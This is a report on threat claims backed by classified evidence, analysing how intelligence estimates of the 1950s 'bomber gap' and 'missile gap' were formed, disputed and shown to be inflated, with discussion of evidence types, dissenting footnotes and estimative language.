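# Threat claims resting on secret evidence: which were inflated, which were right, and what this implies for warnings about AI and biological weapons

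## How a threat claim can rest on secret evidence, and how its truth is later learned

Ministers and intelligence chiefs regularly warn that another state is secretly building a weapon, ask for money, sanctions or a war in response, and say that the evidence must stay classified. In this report, a secret-evidence claim is any public or official statement of a threat whose main supporting evidence the speaker withholds from the people who are supposed to act on it, such as voters, legislators, allied governments or members of the United Nations Security Council. Some of these claims later turned out to be correct, while others described weapons that did not exist.

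Evidence can be withheld in part, even from people with security clearances. In late 1990 American intelligence assessments predicted that a war against Iraq over Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Largely on that basis, several senators with access to classified material, including the chairmen of the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, voted against authorising the war. The ground fighting ended within days. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) quotes a former staffer's explanation that nobody had briefed the Intelligence Committee on American capabilities, such as the planned use of stealth aircraft. The senators had seen the secret conclusions but not the facts they needed to test them.

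### Why officials withhold the evidence

Governments usually withhold evidence to protect sources and methods, meaning the people who supply intelligence and the techniques that collect it. In the United States, the National Security Act of 1947 made this a legal duty by making the Director of Central Intelligence "responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure". A general who learns that a foreign service is listening to his telephone will stop using it. Keeley (2022), in the journal of the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, describes secrecy as the means of keeping a target from learning that a service has access to its information at all. Even publishing a bare conclusion can reveal that access. If only five men attended a meeting, their security police will know where to look once an account of it is public. A target that learns it is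 being watched can also respond cheaply, for example by putting a roof over a loading bay, which costs far less than the satellite whose view it blocks.

Keeley also maintains that agencies hide their work from foreign services, not from their own populations, and that secrecy is not meant to conceal incompetence or malfeasance. The record does not fully support this. In 1977 requesters used the Freedom of Information Act to ask who had done the research under MKULTRA, a CIA programme on the control of human behaviour. The agency declined to name the institutions and individuals, citing its 1947 statutory duty to protect "intelligence sources and methods", and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The phrase suggests agents abroad but also covered American universities, so an outsider who hears it cannot tell how much harm disclosure would do.

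Evidence may also be kept secret because it would help others make the weapon. In 1946 Congress put information on how to make atomic weapons under separate secrecy rules because it would bring anyone who obtained it closer to a bomb, regardless of who had collected it or how. Biological weapons raise the same problem, since a government that wanted to prove that an adversary had made a disease harder to treat might have to explain how the adversary did it.

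These two reasons for secrecy last for different lengths of time. Papers kept secret to protect agents and satellites can be released once the agents have died and the satellites are out of service. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, describes a collection of some 200 documents that the CIA released half a century after the missile gap, the American alarm of the late 1950s over Soviet rockets. Evidence withheld because it contains a working recipe may never reach the public, since the recipe stays dangerous for as long as someone can follow it. Any check on that evidence has to come from experts to whom the government grants access.

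### What each kind of evidence can show

American intelligence estimates are based on human sources, intercepted signals, overhead imagery and open material such as foreign newspapers. Physical samples and trade records also matter in disputes over weapons programmes. Each kind of evidence is good for answering some questions and nearly useless for others.

Human sources include recruited agents, travellers and defectors (people who leave a state or its service and tell another state what they know). They can report what a building is for, who gave an order and what a director said in conversation. Few other sources reveal plans and motives so directly. But people pass on hearsay, know only their own part of a programme, and may want asylum, money or a change of government. Human sources are also very scarce in closed societies. A CIA history of the estimates of the 1950s describes Soviet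 police control as so pervasive that human reporting was of doubtful value on most targets, including the military.

Intercepted signals include telephone calls and the radio data that a missile transmits in flight. They can establish that a test took place or that one headquarters commands another, and recorded conversations preserve the speakers' own words. But the speakers may be misinformed or lying, and a listener who starts hearing a conversation partway through may misunderstand it.

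Overhead imagery, meaning photographs taken from aircraft and satellites, best shows the location, size and number of objects that are outdoors. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA office that drafted the national estimates, imagined a briefing officer with photographs of a new airfield. The officer can state almost as fact that the longest runway measures 10,000 feet. He is making a judgment when he says the field is "almost certainly" military, based on the aircraft parked there and the look of the support buildings. He is guessing when he says the owner will lengthen the runway for strategic bombers, a decision the owner may not have made yet. All three statements come from the same photographs, and a listener who hears them in the same tone of voice may give them equal weight. Coverage is also limited, so an absence of missiles in the pictures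 means little until the aircraft or satellite has photographed the places where missiles could be.

A physical sample is a piece of the suspected substance or of material that may carry traces of it, such as soil, leaves, blood or dust from an air filter. A laboratory can often identify a substance with great confidence, and a second laboratory can repeat the test if enough material remains, which makes samples unusually easy for outsiders to check. But samples rarely settle how the substance got there. It may occur naturally, or someone may have contaminated the sample on its way to the laboratory. Chemistry alone also cannot identify who gave an order.

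Trade records (invoices, export licences, shipping papers) show what a buyer acquired and when, which gives a rough upper limit on what the buyer could have made from those purchases. But many goods have both civilian and military uses, as with a fermenter that can grow vaccine or anthrax. Iraq did order aluminium tubes, for example, but in 2002 American agencies disagreed about their purpose, with most judging that they were meant for enriching uranium.

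Every kind of evidence has its own blind spot, so analysts look for independent corroboration, which is support from a second source that does not draw on the first. Independence is easy to overestimate when evidence is secret. Reports from three foreign services can look like three confirmations when they all rely on the same exile, and the public cannot discover this.

### National Intelligence Estimates and their footnotes

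In several of the American cases the key document is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. NIEs in their modern form date from 1950. Policymakers or congressional leaders usually request them. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, an intelligence officer then circulates terms of reference that set the questions and the schedule, and analysts from several agencies write the first draft. Officials from all the agencies argue over the draft, the agency heads consider it, and the result goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two intelligence committees of Congress. The negotiation can be slow, but the whole process took four weeks for the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

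An agency that loses the argument can record a dissent. During the Cold War, the estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, and the other agency chiefs could not outvote him, but they could state their own view in a footnote. In *An Intelligence Role for the Footnote*, Alexander (2007) complains about the neglect of scholarly footnotes and points out that in intelligence jargon a footnote chiefly means a major disagreement rather than a reference to a source. A reader of an estimate might well learn which agency objected to a sentence without learning what evidence supported it.

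A lack of dissenting footnotes in an intelligence assessment does not prove that agencies broadly agreed. Robert Carlin spent over a decade as a division chief in the State Department's intelligence bureau. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (2005), he writes that an agency "takes" a footnote after much arguing and others may "join" it, but senior officials are reluctant to dissent this way, and some agencies stay silent in the hope that the State Department will object for them. He also strongly hints that drafters sometimes changed the main text at a late stage to make a dissent look pointless. Dissenting agencies can have their own interests too. The Congressional Research Service notes that agency perspectives can shape conclusions when a judgment about a threat bears on the size of American forces, so an armed service might dissent to protect its budget.

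The wording of the main text can also mislead readers about how likely a threat is. In March 1951 an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant, Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He later proposed a fixed scale, on which "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take 12, but it never became binding. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), by Abbot Smith, who also worked on estimates, treats "probably" as about 60 percent, just below Kent's range for "probable".

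Public summaries leave out still more. In December 2007 the US government released the key judgments of an intelligence estimate on Iran. The agencies had high confidence that Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and moderate-to-high confidence that it was at a minimum keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, so quoting either judgment without the other is misleading.

### Four kinds of claim

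"They have the weapon" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. A claim of existence is that something exists, such as a factory, a missile or a stockpile, and a claim of quantity is about how much of it there is. A claim of intention is about what its owner has decided to do with it, and a forecast is about what will exist later. Analysts capture part of this difference by distinguishing capability, which is what an adversary could build, from intention, which is what it has decided to build.

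Suppose an invented state, Varda, has a plant that its government calls a pesticide works. A chemist defects and says the plant makes nerve agent. Satellite photographs show air scrubbers and a double fence, and analysts estimate from the building's size that it could make 400 tonnes a year. The plant has stood for five years, so officials in a neighbouring country announce that Varda has 2,000 tonnes of nerve agent. A decade later Varda's government falls, and inspectors learn from the production logs that the plant made nerve agent for one month a year and pesticide the rest of the time. Varda had therefore made about 170 tonnes of nerve agent when the officials announced their figure.

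The officials were right that the weapon existed, and the chemist had told the truth. But the officials overestimated the quantity by a factor of twelve, because they multiplied the plant's yearly capacity by the number of years and assumed that it made nothing but the weapon. No photograph could have shown them this error. Suppose they had also announced that Varda meant to arm a guerrilla movement and that the stock would double in another five years. The claim about intention would remain unproven if the logs contained nothing about guerrillas, and if Varda had shut the line down because of the accusation, nobody could ever know whether the forecast was sound.

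Forecasts deserve particular caution because they usually contain a hidden claim about intention. The foreword to a March 1956 estimate of Soviet forces, which the CIA history reproduces, says that the evidence was incomplete and that the estimate therefore relied partly on judgments of how Soviet leaders might see their own needs. It describes the 1959 forces as ones that the Soviet Union could acquire and probably would, but says that this could not be predicted with confidence. Smith, looking back over nearly two decades of such work, called the projection of weapon numbers "the most precarious of all estimative exercises".

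### How to score a claim

Scoring a case means comparing what officials said at the time, in their own words and with their own qualifiers where these survive, with what independent evidence later showed. A claim counts as inflated if later evidence showed it to be false or far too large. It counts as vindicated if evidence independent of the claimant later confirmed its central assertion. A programme counts as underestimated if it proved larger or more advanced than officials had judged. More than one label can apply to the same case. For example, the claims made by Varda's accusers were vindicated on existence but inflated on quantity.

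Independent evidence usually comes from inspectors, archives opened after a regime falls, an admission by the programme's owner, or people who worked in the programme and had no part in the original accusation. A government adds no evidence by repeating its claim. Independent evidence can come too late to help anyone decide on a budget or a bombing raid. The senators of 1991 learned within weeks that the forecast of a long war was wrong, but other verdicts have taken decades.

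Even with the archives open, how well an estimate did can be a matter of opinion. In March 1953 an estimate stated that the Soviet Union might test a thermonuclear device by mid-1955. On 18 August 1953 another stated that a test was possible at any time. Analysts soon confirmed that the first test had taken place some days before the second estimate appeared. Smith thought this performance could be seen as good or bad. He had once tried to work out a batting average for the whole series, some 1,200 to 1,500 papers with at least 25,000 separate judgments, and found it impossible. Many of the judgments were too easy to deserve credit. Others concerned events that would follow only if the United States did something it then never did. And if a warning led Washington to prevent the event, he could not say whether the estimate had been right. He thought the estimates had been good on the whole,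 but admitted he was biased. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a critical study of Kent and his office, concludes instead that the estimates were often wrong.

Single cases are easier to judge than a whole series, though the famous ones are not a fair sample of all the warnings governments have issued. Some cases will never be clearly settled. A state may burn its files or refuse inspection until the traces are gone. Scientists may examine the same samples and disagree, and the one official who knew what the leader intended may die without telling anyone. Such cases have to be treated as unresolved, even if one side has declared them settled.

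## The bomber gap, 1955–1958

In the mid-1950s many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States in long-range bombers, which newspapers and politicians called the bomber gap. Neither side yet had missiles that could cross an ocean, so a nuclear attack on American cities would have to come by aircraft. Older Soviet bombers could attack most of the United States only on one-way missions, but two newer types caused worry. The Bison, which early American papers call the Type 37, was a four-engine jet that analysts compared with the American B-52. The Bear was a turboprop with a longer range.

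### From ten aircraft to several hundred

A single Bison bomber flew in Moscow's May Day parade in 1954. During rehearsals for the 1955 parade, Western observers saw as many as ten in formation. *May Day* (1955), a National Security Council briefing dated 27 April, describes how the US Air Force interpreted the sighting. Intelligence agencies had expected series production to begin in the third quarter of 1955 and about 50 Bisons to be in service by mid-1957. Air Force analysts now reasoned that if ten could fly together, at least seventeen must exist, presumably because part of any fleet is always on the ground. They concluded that production had started in August 1954, about a year earlier than expected. Assuming that output would climb to 13 a month, they projected 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957.

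Only the figure of ten aircraft came from observation. The seventeen came from a rule of thumb, and the 13 a month was a guess about what Soviet leaders would order their factories to build. American analysts also may not have understood Soviet plans very well. According to the same briefing, observers at the rehearsals had seen the Bear for the first time, and the agencies could not explain why the Soviet Union would want a second heavy bomber when it seemed to need a tanker more.

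Most accounts of the bomber gap begin later, with a trick at the Aviation Day air show in July 1955. In the popular version, ten Bison bombers flew past the reviewing stand, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28. In the CIA history of the estimates, the same ten aircraft passed in different formations to suggest at least 20, from which analysts could assume a fleet of up to 40. In a third version, given by Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, in *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times and observers counted 60.

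These versions cannot all be right. The count of 28 requires eighteen real Bisons, but according to the CIA history, the Soviet Union had probably built only ten. That history is also inconsistent about dates, placing the surprising number of Bisons at the May Day display on one page and at Aviation Day on another. None of the three versions quotes a report by anyone who counted the aircraft at the airfield. A repeated fly-past is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

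The Air Force already had its figure of 247 in April, before the July show, so the trick cannot have produced it. The figure was based on ten aircraft seen at the same time, which circling could not fake. The July display may have made people readier to believe in a large programme, but the Air Force was already extrapolating from a few aircraft to hundreds.

By March 1956 the agencies had agreed on the forecast in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), also known as NIE 11-56. They estimated that operational units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears on 1 January 1956, though they called the evidence for the Bears tenuous. They forecast that 400 Bisons and 300 Bears would be in service in mid-1959, and that Soviet factories would have built about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by then. That meant building about 16 Bisons a month for three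 and a half years.

The drafters admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us", so they argued from Soviet motives. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would feel obliged to strengthen their ability to strike the United States, would have to rely mainly on aircraft until missiles were ready, and would therefore put a substantial effort into bombers. Each step is reasonable, but the argument assumes that the Soviet Union would build what it needed. The drafters themselves listed the possibility that Soviet leaders would prefer to speed up their missile program, which is roughly what happened. Later in 1956 another estimate, NIE 11-4-56, forecast about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

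### The Air Force's stake in the number

A large Soviet bomber force was a reason to build a larger American one, and advocates of air power had been arguing for more bombers well before anyone saw a Soviet Bison bomber. In January 1948 a presidential commission on air policy called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable.

In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on American air power. As Krepon recounts, the hearings concluded that the Soviet Union already had more bombers in the B-52's class than the United States did, and that it would gain air superiority between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 on and might therefore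 feel that it should attack. The newspaper columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that the Soviets would soon have a commanding lead. The secret estimate of that March included a page of reservations that LeMay's listeners did not hear.

None of this shows that Air Force officers invented their figures. The CIA and the other agencies had agreed to the forecast for 1959, and officers could have believed it in good faith. But the Air Force was the service that stood to gain most from high estimates, it produced some of the highest, and outsiders could not check them.

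### What the U-2 photographs settled

In the usual account, the bomber gap ended when a new American spy plane, the U-2, flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and found the bombers missing. *The End of the Bomber Gap*, a passage from Pedlow and Welzenbach's CIA history of the aircraft, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (1992), gives this version. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. Photo interpreters worked on the film until the end of August. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the interpreters found none at any of the nine long-range bomber bases in the pictures. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, later called it "million-dollar" photography. According to the passage, the interpreters' findings settled the controversy.

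The next year's estimates do not support this. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), issued in January, six months after the flights, still forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears. In November, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957) lowered the agencies' forecast only to 400–600 heavy bombers for 1960. Officials who wanted more U-2 flights after the first Soviet satellite launch that autumn wrote in the CIA's *Proposed AQUATONE Coverage of Soviet Long Range Aviation Capabilities* that "hard facts are extremely sparse" on how many Bears and Bisons existed, and blamed this for the disagreement among the agencies.

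The photographs had not ended the argument, partly because they did not cover everything. The CIA's *Highest Priority Targets*, dated 1 May 1957, includes airfields at Engels and Poltava and aircraft plants at Kazan and Irkutsk. An undated CIA list with the same title groups all four under heavy bombers, the airfields for counting aircraft and the plants for production.

The photographs were also poor evidence about the future. The agreed estimate of March 1956 had put only about 40 Bisons in service, and the Air Force's intelligence chief had agreed to it. Finding none at nine bases therefore weakened the Air Force's claim of nearly 100 much more than it weakened the forecast for 1959, which depended on aircraft not yet built. To refute the forecast, analysts needed to know how fast the factories were building bombers.

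According to a rival popular account, the U-2 made matters worse because a pilot photographed about 30 Bisons on an airfield near Leningrad on 9 July 1956, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases. The sighting is compatible with the nine empty bases if that airfield was not one of them. The multiplication is hard to believe, because the official count for 1 October 1956 was 40 Bisons, the same as before the flights.

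The better evidence against the forecast appears in a footnote to the January 1957 estimate. The Army's intelligence chief noted that reaching 500 Bisons by mid-1960 would require an average of more than 10 a month. Current evidence showed two or three a month, and the rate had been roughly constant for some time. He proposed a range of 180 to 500, with the lower figure based on the existing rate. The main text supports the figure of 800 heavy bombers by citing an increase in the number of bomber regiments, the replacement of older aircraft, signs of work on refuelling in flight, and the apparent intent behind building the two types at all. The Army countered that some of the new regiments might be meant for tankers.

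Another footnote contains a caution that had been dropped from the agreed text. In March 1956 all the agencies accepted the foreword's warning that the forecast was uncertain. In January 1957 the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff asked for a nearly identical warning, but had to put it in a footnote because the CIA, the Air Force and the others would not accept it in the text. By then the evidence for the forecast was weaker than a year earlier.

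### How large the error was

On 16 May 1957 the board in Kent's office that oversaw the estimates compared the forecast with its counts of Soviet bombers. Its memorandum, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), gives 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears in operational units. NIE 11-4-56 had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The board agreed that this called the figure of 800 into question, but advised against correcting it immediately because its counts were minimums, there was inconclusive evidence that Bison production was at last rising, and it expected better information within months. It also doubted that it was wise to publish a new bomber figure apart from the other military forecasts, and it called the subject "critical and contentious". The old forecast therefore stood for another six months.

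John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, later compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates in a memo to the staff secretary (*Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*). The table below also includes the two earlier forecasts.

| Date of estimate | Heavy bombers forecast for 1959 | Heavy bombers forecast for 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | 700 | none given |
| January 1957 | none given | 800 |
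| November 1957 | 250–450 | 400–600 |
| 1958 | 100–150 | 100–200 |

The agencies had projected 220 heavy bombers for mid-1957, about three times the 65 to 85 that the board found. The error was larger for the Bear than for the Bison. The March 1956 forecast for 1959 was about five to seven times the 1958 figure, and the forecast of 800 for 1960 was four to eight times the 1958 figure. The 1958 figures include tankers, which the two earliest forecasts leave out, so a like-for-like comparison would show a slightly larger error.

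The 1958 figures were also estimates, but eventual Soviet production also suggests that the earlier forecast was too high. According to the CIA history, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, compared with the 700 that analysts had expected by mid-1959, and had about 100 Bears in service through the Cold War. Other tallies put Bison production at about 125, which would still make the forecast more than five times too high. The agreed count of bombers in service was never wildly wrong, but the forecast of how many would follow was badly inflated.

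In 1954, before anyone had seen ten Bisons together, the agencies had made a more accurate forecast of about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The forecast may have been partly lucky, but a genuine sighting then led the analysts away from a figure that was close to the truth.

The 1958 estimate explained the lower numbers by saying that Soviet leaders had probably decided, within the previous year or so, to forgo a rapid build-up with their present bombers. This explanation is generous to the earlier forecast, which was bad. If output had stayed at two or three Bisons a month since well before January 1957, the rapid build-up had probably never begun.

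The services had meanwhile split over the November 1957 figures in ways that suited their budgets. The Air Force held that the range covered only bombers and that tankers should be added. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures too high, and the Navy favoured the bottom of the range. The Army competed with the Air Force for money, so it had reason to prefer a low estimate of the Soviet bomber force. But its January objection still deserved attention, because it rested on a production rate and a division calculation that any reader with a security clearance could repeat.

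### A correction that Congress distrusted

According to the CIA's account, the White House immediately used the U-2 photographs to refuse Air Force requests for additional B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets. It is harder to say how much the scare had already added to American spending. The United States eventually built almost 750 B-52s, and some accounts attribute that fleet to the bomber gap, but the Air Force had wanted more bombers since the 1940s and would have asked for many of them anyway.

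In November 1956 the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production, based on U-2 photographs, without naming the source. Members of Congress had listened to months of alarming testimony that year, and some did not know that the U-2 existed. They suspected either that someone had inflated the earlier figures to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered the new ones reduced to hold down military spending. Nobody in the White House, the CIA or the Air Force could tell them about the photographs. In March 1957 a CIA officer sent the agency's Legislative Counsel a copy of its *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957), which suggests that the subject still mattered for relations with Congress. The text remains classified.

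Secrecy also slowed the correction within the CIA. Its security office let only people in particular jobs see the U-2 photographs and kept U-2 information out of CIA publications, so many analysts who could have used the photographs never saw them. This may partly explain why the CIA gave out lower production figures in November 1956 but put its name to a forecast of 500 Bisons two months later.

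The suspicion in Congress was reasonable. Officials with known interests in the size of the defence budget had given members two sets of numbers without the evidence for either, so the members judged the numbers by those interests. Their first suspicion was partly right, since the earlier forecasts were far too high and the Air Force benefited from them, although the declassified estimates do not show deliberate inflation. Their second suspicion was wrong about the main reason the numbers changed, which was the photographs, but the members had no way to find that out.

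## The missile gap and the satellites that ended it, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States would soon cut its forecasts of the Soviet bomber force sharply and forecast a large missile force instead. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred ICBMs when the United States had only a few dozen. They called this expected difference the missile gap.

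### Five hundred missiles

On 10 December 1957 the intelligence agencies approved a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. They expected the first ten missiles to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 missiles one year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. According to a CIA briefing written the next day, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), the agencies had previously expected the first ten in 1960 or 1961.

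The drafters explained in a footnote that they had "arbitrarily defined" 500 missiles as a substantial capability; the figure did not come from any observation of Soviet factories or bases. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan suggests that it came from an earlier Air Force belief that the Soviet Union needed about 500 bombers to attack its American targets. In his account, when the bombers did not appear, Air Force analysts applied the same number to missiles. The January 1957 forecast of 500 Bison bombers fits this explanation, although the footnote gives no reason for the choice.

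The Soviet test programme soon looked too small for such a force. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile, told Senator Symington that the true number was much higher and that CIA staff were keeping it from Allen Dulles. Symington brought Lanphier to see Dulles in August. Dulles asked the Air Force colonel who chaired the agencies' missile committee to investigate, and the colonel found nothing to support the charge. The committee guessed that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

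Lanphier objected that six tests were too few to fit the official forecast, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty before anyone could rely on it. He was right that the test count and the forecast conflicted, but he concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, when in fact the forecast was wrong.

### How testing became a forecast

In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history written by Parkinson and Potter in the early 1970s, reports that CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a June 1959 paper.

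That August Dulles convened a panel of missile engineers and officers, known as the Hyland panel after Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. By the panel's previous meeting, in November 1958, the Soviet Union had carried out ten ICBM tests, and the members expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. There had been only 15. They concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, which contradicted the earlier belief in a crash effort, but they still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962. They took the low number of tests as evidence that the Soviet Union was building its force slowly, and did not ask whether it wanted a large force of these missiles.

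American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy its first ICBM, which they called the SS-6, because it was still testing the missile and they had seen no sign of a successor. But Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few. The SS-6 was reliable, but its fuel had to be kept extremely cold and could not stay in the tanks for long, and each site needed enormous support facilities. It was more useful for launching spacecraft. Parkinson and Potter regard the failure to detect the decision to limit deployment as the main flaw in the next estimate, though they add that continued testing was the strongest evidence the analysts had.

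The agencies approved that estimate, NIE 11-8-59, on 9 February 1960. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published its conclusions as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The drafters calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be confident of severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force. They thought building that many would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They therefore assumed the Soviet Union wanted a smaller force, big enough to deter an American attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the forecast was the output of one missile factory and the high end the output of two.

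The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established, when they had studied the whole programme.

| Date | Actual number | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agreed forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 but only four to five times too high for mid-1963, because by then the Soviet Union was deploying a better missile. The Air Force's intelligence chief, General James Walsh, dissented because he believed Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it. But his figure for mid-1961 was within the agreed range, so the CIA was about as wrong as the Air Force on the most urgent date. The Army and Navy chose the bottom of the range, 140, which was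 still far too high.

### Dulles before the Senate

Dulles presented these figures on 29 January 1960 to a closed joint hearing of two Senate committees, both chaired by Lyndon Johnson. The senators were already suspicious. In 1959, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A week before the hearing, his successor, Thomas Gates, had told a House committee that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Johnson said he wanted to find out "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

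Dulles answered that the lower figures came from better evidence as well as a new yardstick. He reported 21 successful Soviet firings to a range of 3,500 nautical miles or more, 15 of them in 1959. About a fifth of the missiles had failed after launch. He said that "for planning purposes" the Soviet Union had about ten operational ICBMs, and acknowledged that the Air Force expected faster growth later. When he could not say how many missiles had failed on the ground, Symington asked whether he did not know or did not want to say. Dulles replied that the CIA received little information on such failures, and that its sources on all failures were highly sensitive. The senators remained sceptical.

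The senators had reason to distrust a forecast that had fallen just as the method changed, and Dulles could not show them the evidence they needed to judge it. They pressed him to defend his figures because they thought them too low, but the figures were many times too high.

### The missing workers

The hearing angered Dulles, and he ordered a new search of the evidence. By April 1960 an interagency working group had reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It judged four others possible and none probable, could not decide about twelve, and classed the rest as doubtful or negative. The Air Force had used its own long list of suspected sites in a briefing without giving the data to the agencies' missile committee. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to make a formal demand before his own service supplied the list.

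Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led a new CIA task force of about 30 analysts, looked for the traces that a large Soviet missile programme ought to leave. American contractors told them what it took to build missile bases in the United States. From this, Inlow calculated that acquiring 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, and many factories. Nobody had found signs of activity on that scale. The calculation assumed that Soviet builders worked much as American ones did, and it could not rule out a few dozen missiles, but the lack of such signs was strong evidence against several hundred.

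The Air Force replied that American intelligence had not yet looked in the right places. U-2 aircraft had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had suspended the flights for sixteen months during the controversy. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose targets included the suspected sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. Intelligence officers at SAC went further than the Air Force staff in Washington. According to Kaplan, they claimed in briefings that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

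The more likely analysts were to spot any missiles that existed, the more an absence of sightings proves. Suppose the Soviet Union had fifteen missile complexes scattered at random across the likely areas, and analysts would recognise any that they photographed. If the photographs covered a tenth of those areas, the chance of missing all fifteen would be about one in five. The chance would fall to about one in 75 if they covered a quarter, and about one in 33,000 if they covered half. The Air Force's reply was therefore reasonable while coverage was thin, but would become very weak as coverage grew.

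Gaps in the photographs also explained only why nobody had seen launch sites. They did not explain why there were so few test flights, which American sensors could detect without a camera overhead, or why the other activity that a programme this large should have produced was absent. Parkinson and Potter draw the same distinction. The Army's intelligence chief made a related point in a footnote to the next estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. He wrote that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications" and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates.

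The Air Force made a worse mistake in June 1961, when its intelligence chief cited Soviet secrecy and the lack of coverage among his reasons for believing there were at least 120 launchers. Poor coverage justifies a wider range of estimates, including low ones, but it cannot by itself make a high number more likely.

Officials also had reasons to discount the Army and Navy. Both competed with the Air Force for money, and the Navy was about to deploy its own Polaris missile submarines. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. An official who judged the services by their motives and past record could easily have rejected the Army and Navy forecast, which was the best available.

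The agencies could not agree on a forecast in August 1960, so their estimate set out three possible Soviet programmes. Dulles favoured one that would produce 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. For mid-1961, Dulles's figure was 150, the Air Force's was 200, and the Army and Navy's was 50, according to an unofficial copy of the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, and its drafters admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range.

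### How the claim reached the public

These disagreements were secret, and the highest forecasts became the most widely known. The Air Force could cite forecasts of a large Soviet missile force to argue for more American bombers and missiles, and General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, said in public that the Soviet Union could destroy the American retaliatory force. Sympathetic officers and contractors made the same case to Symington, and intelligence judgments reached the press through selective leaks. The columnist Joseph Alsop, Stewart Alsop's brother, promoted the claim of a missile gap.

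Secrecy also misled people who believed they were testing the forecasts carefully. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the annual estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND's analysts then received mostly Air Force figures and believed the Soviet Union might have 500 missiles. To allow for error, they repeated their surprise-attack calculations with 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know some agencies expected only 50.

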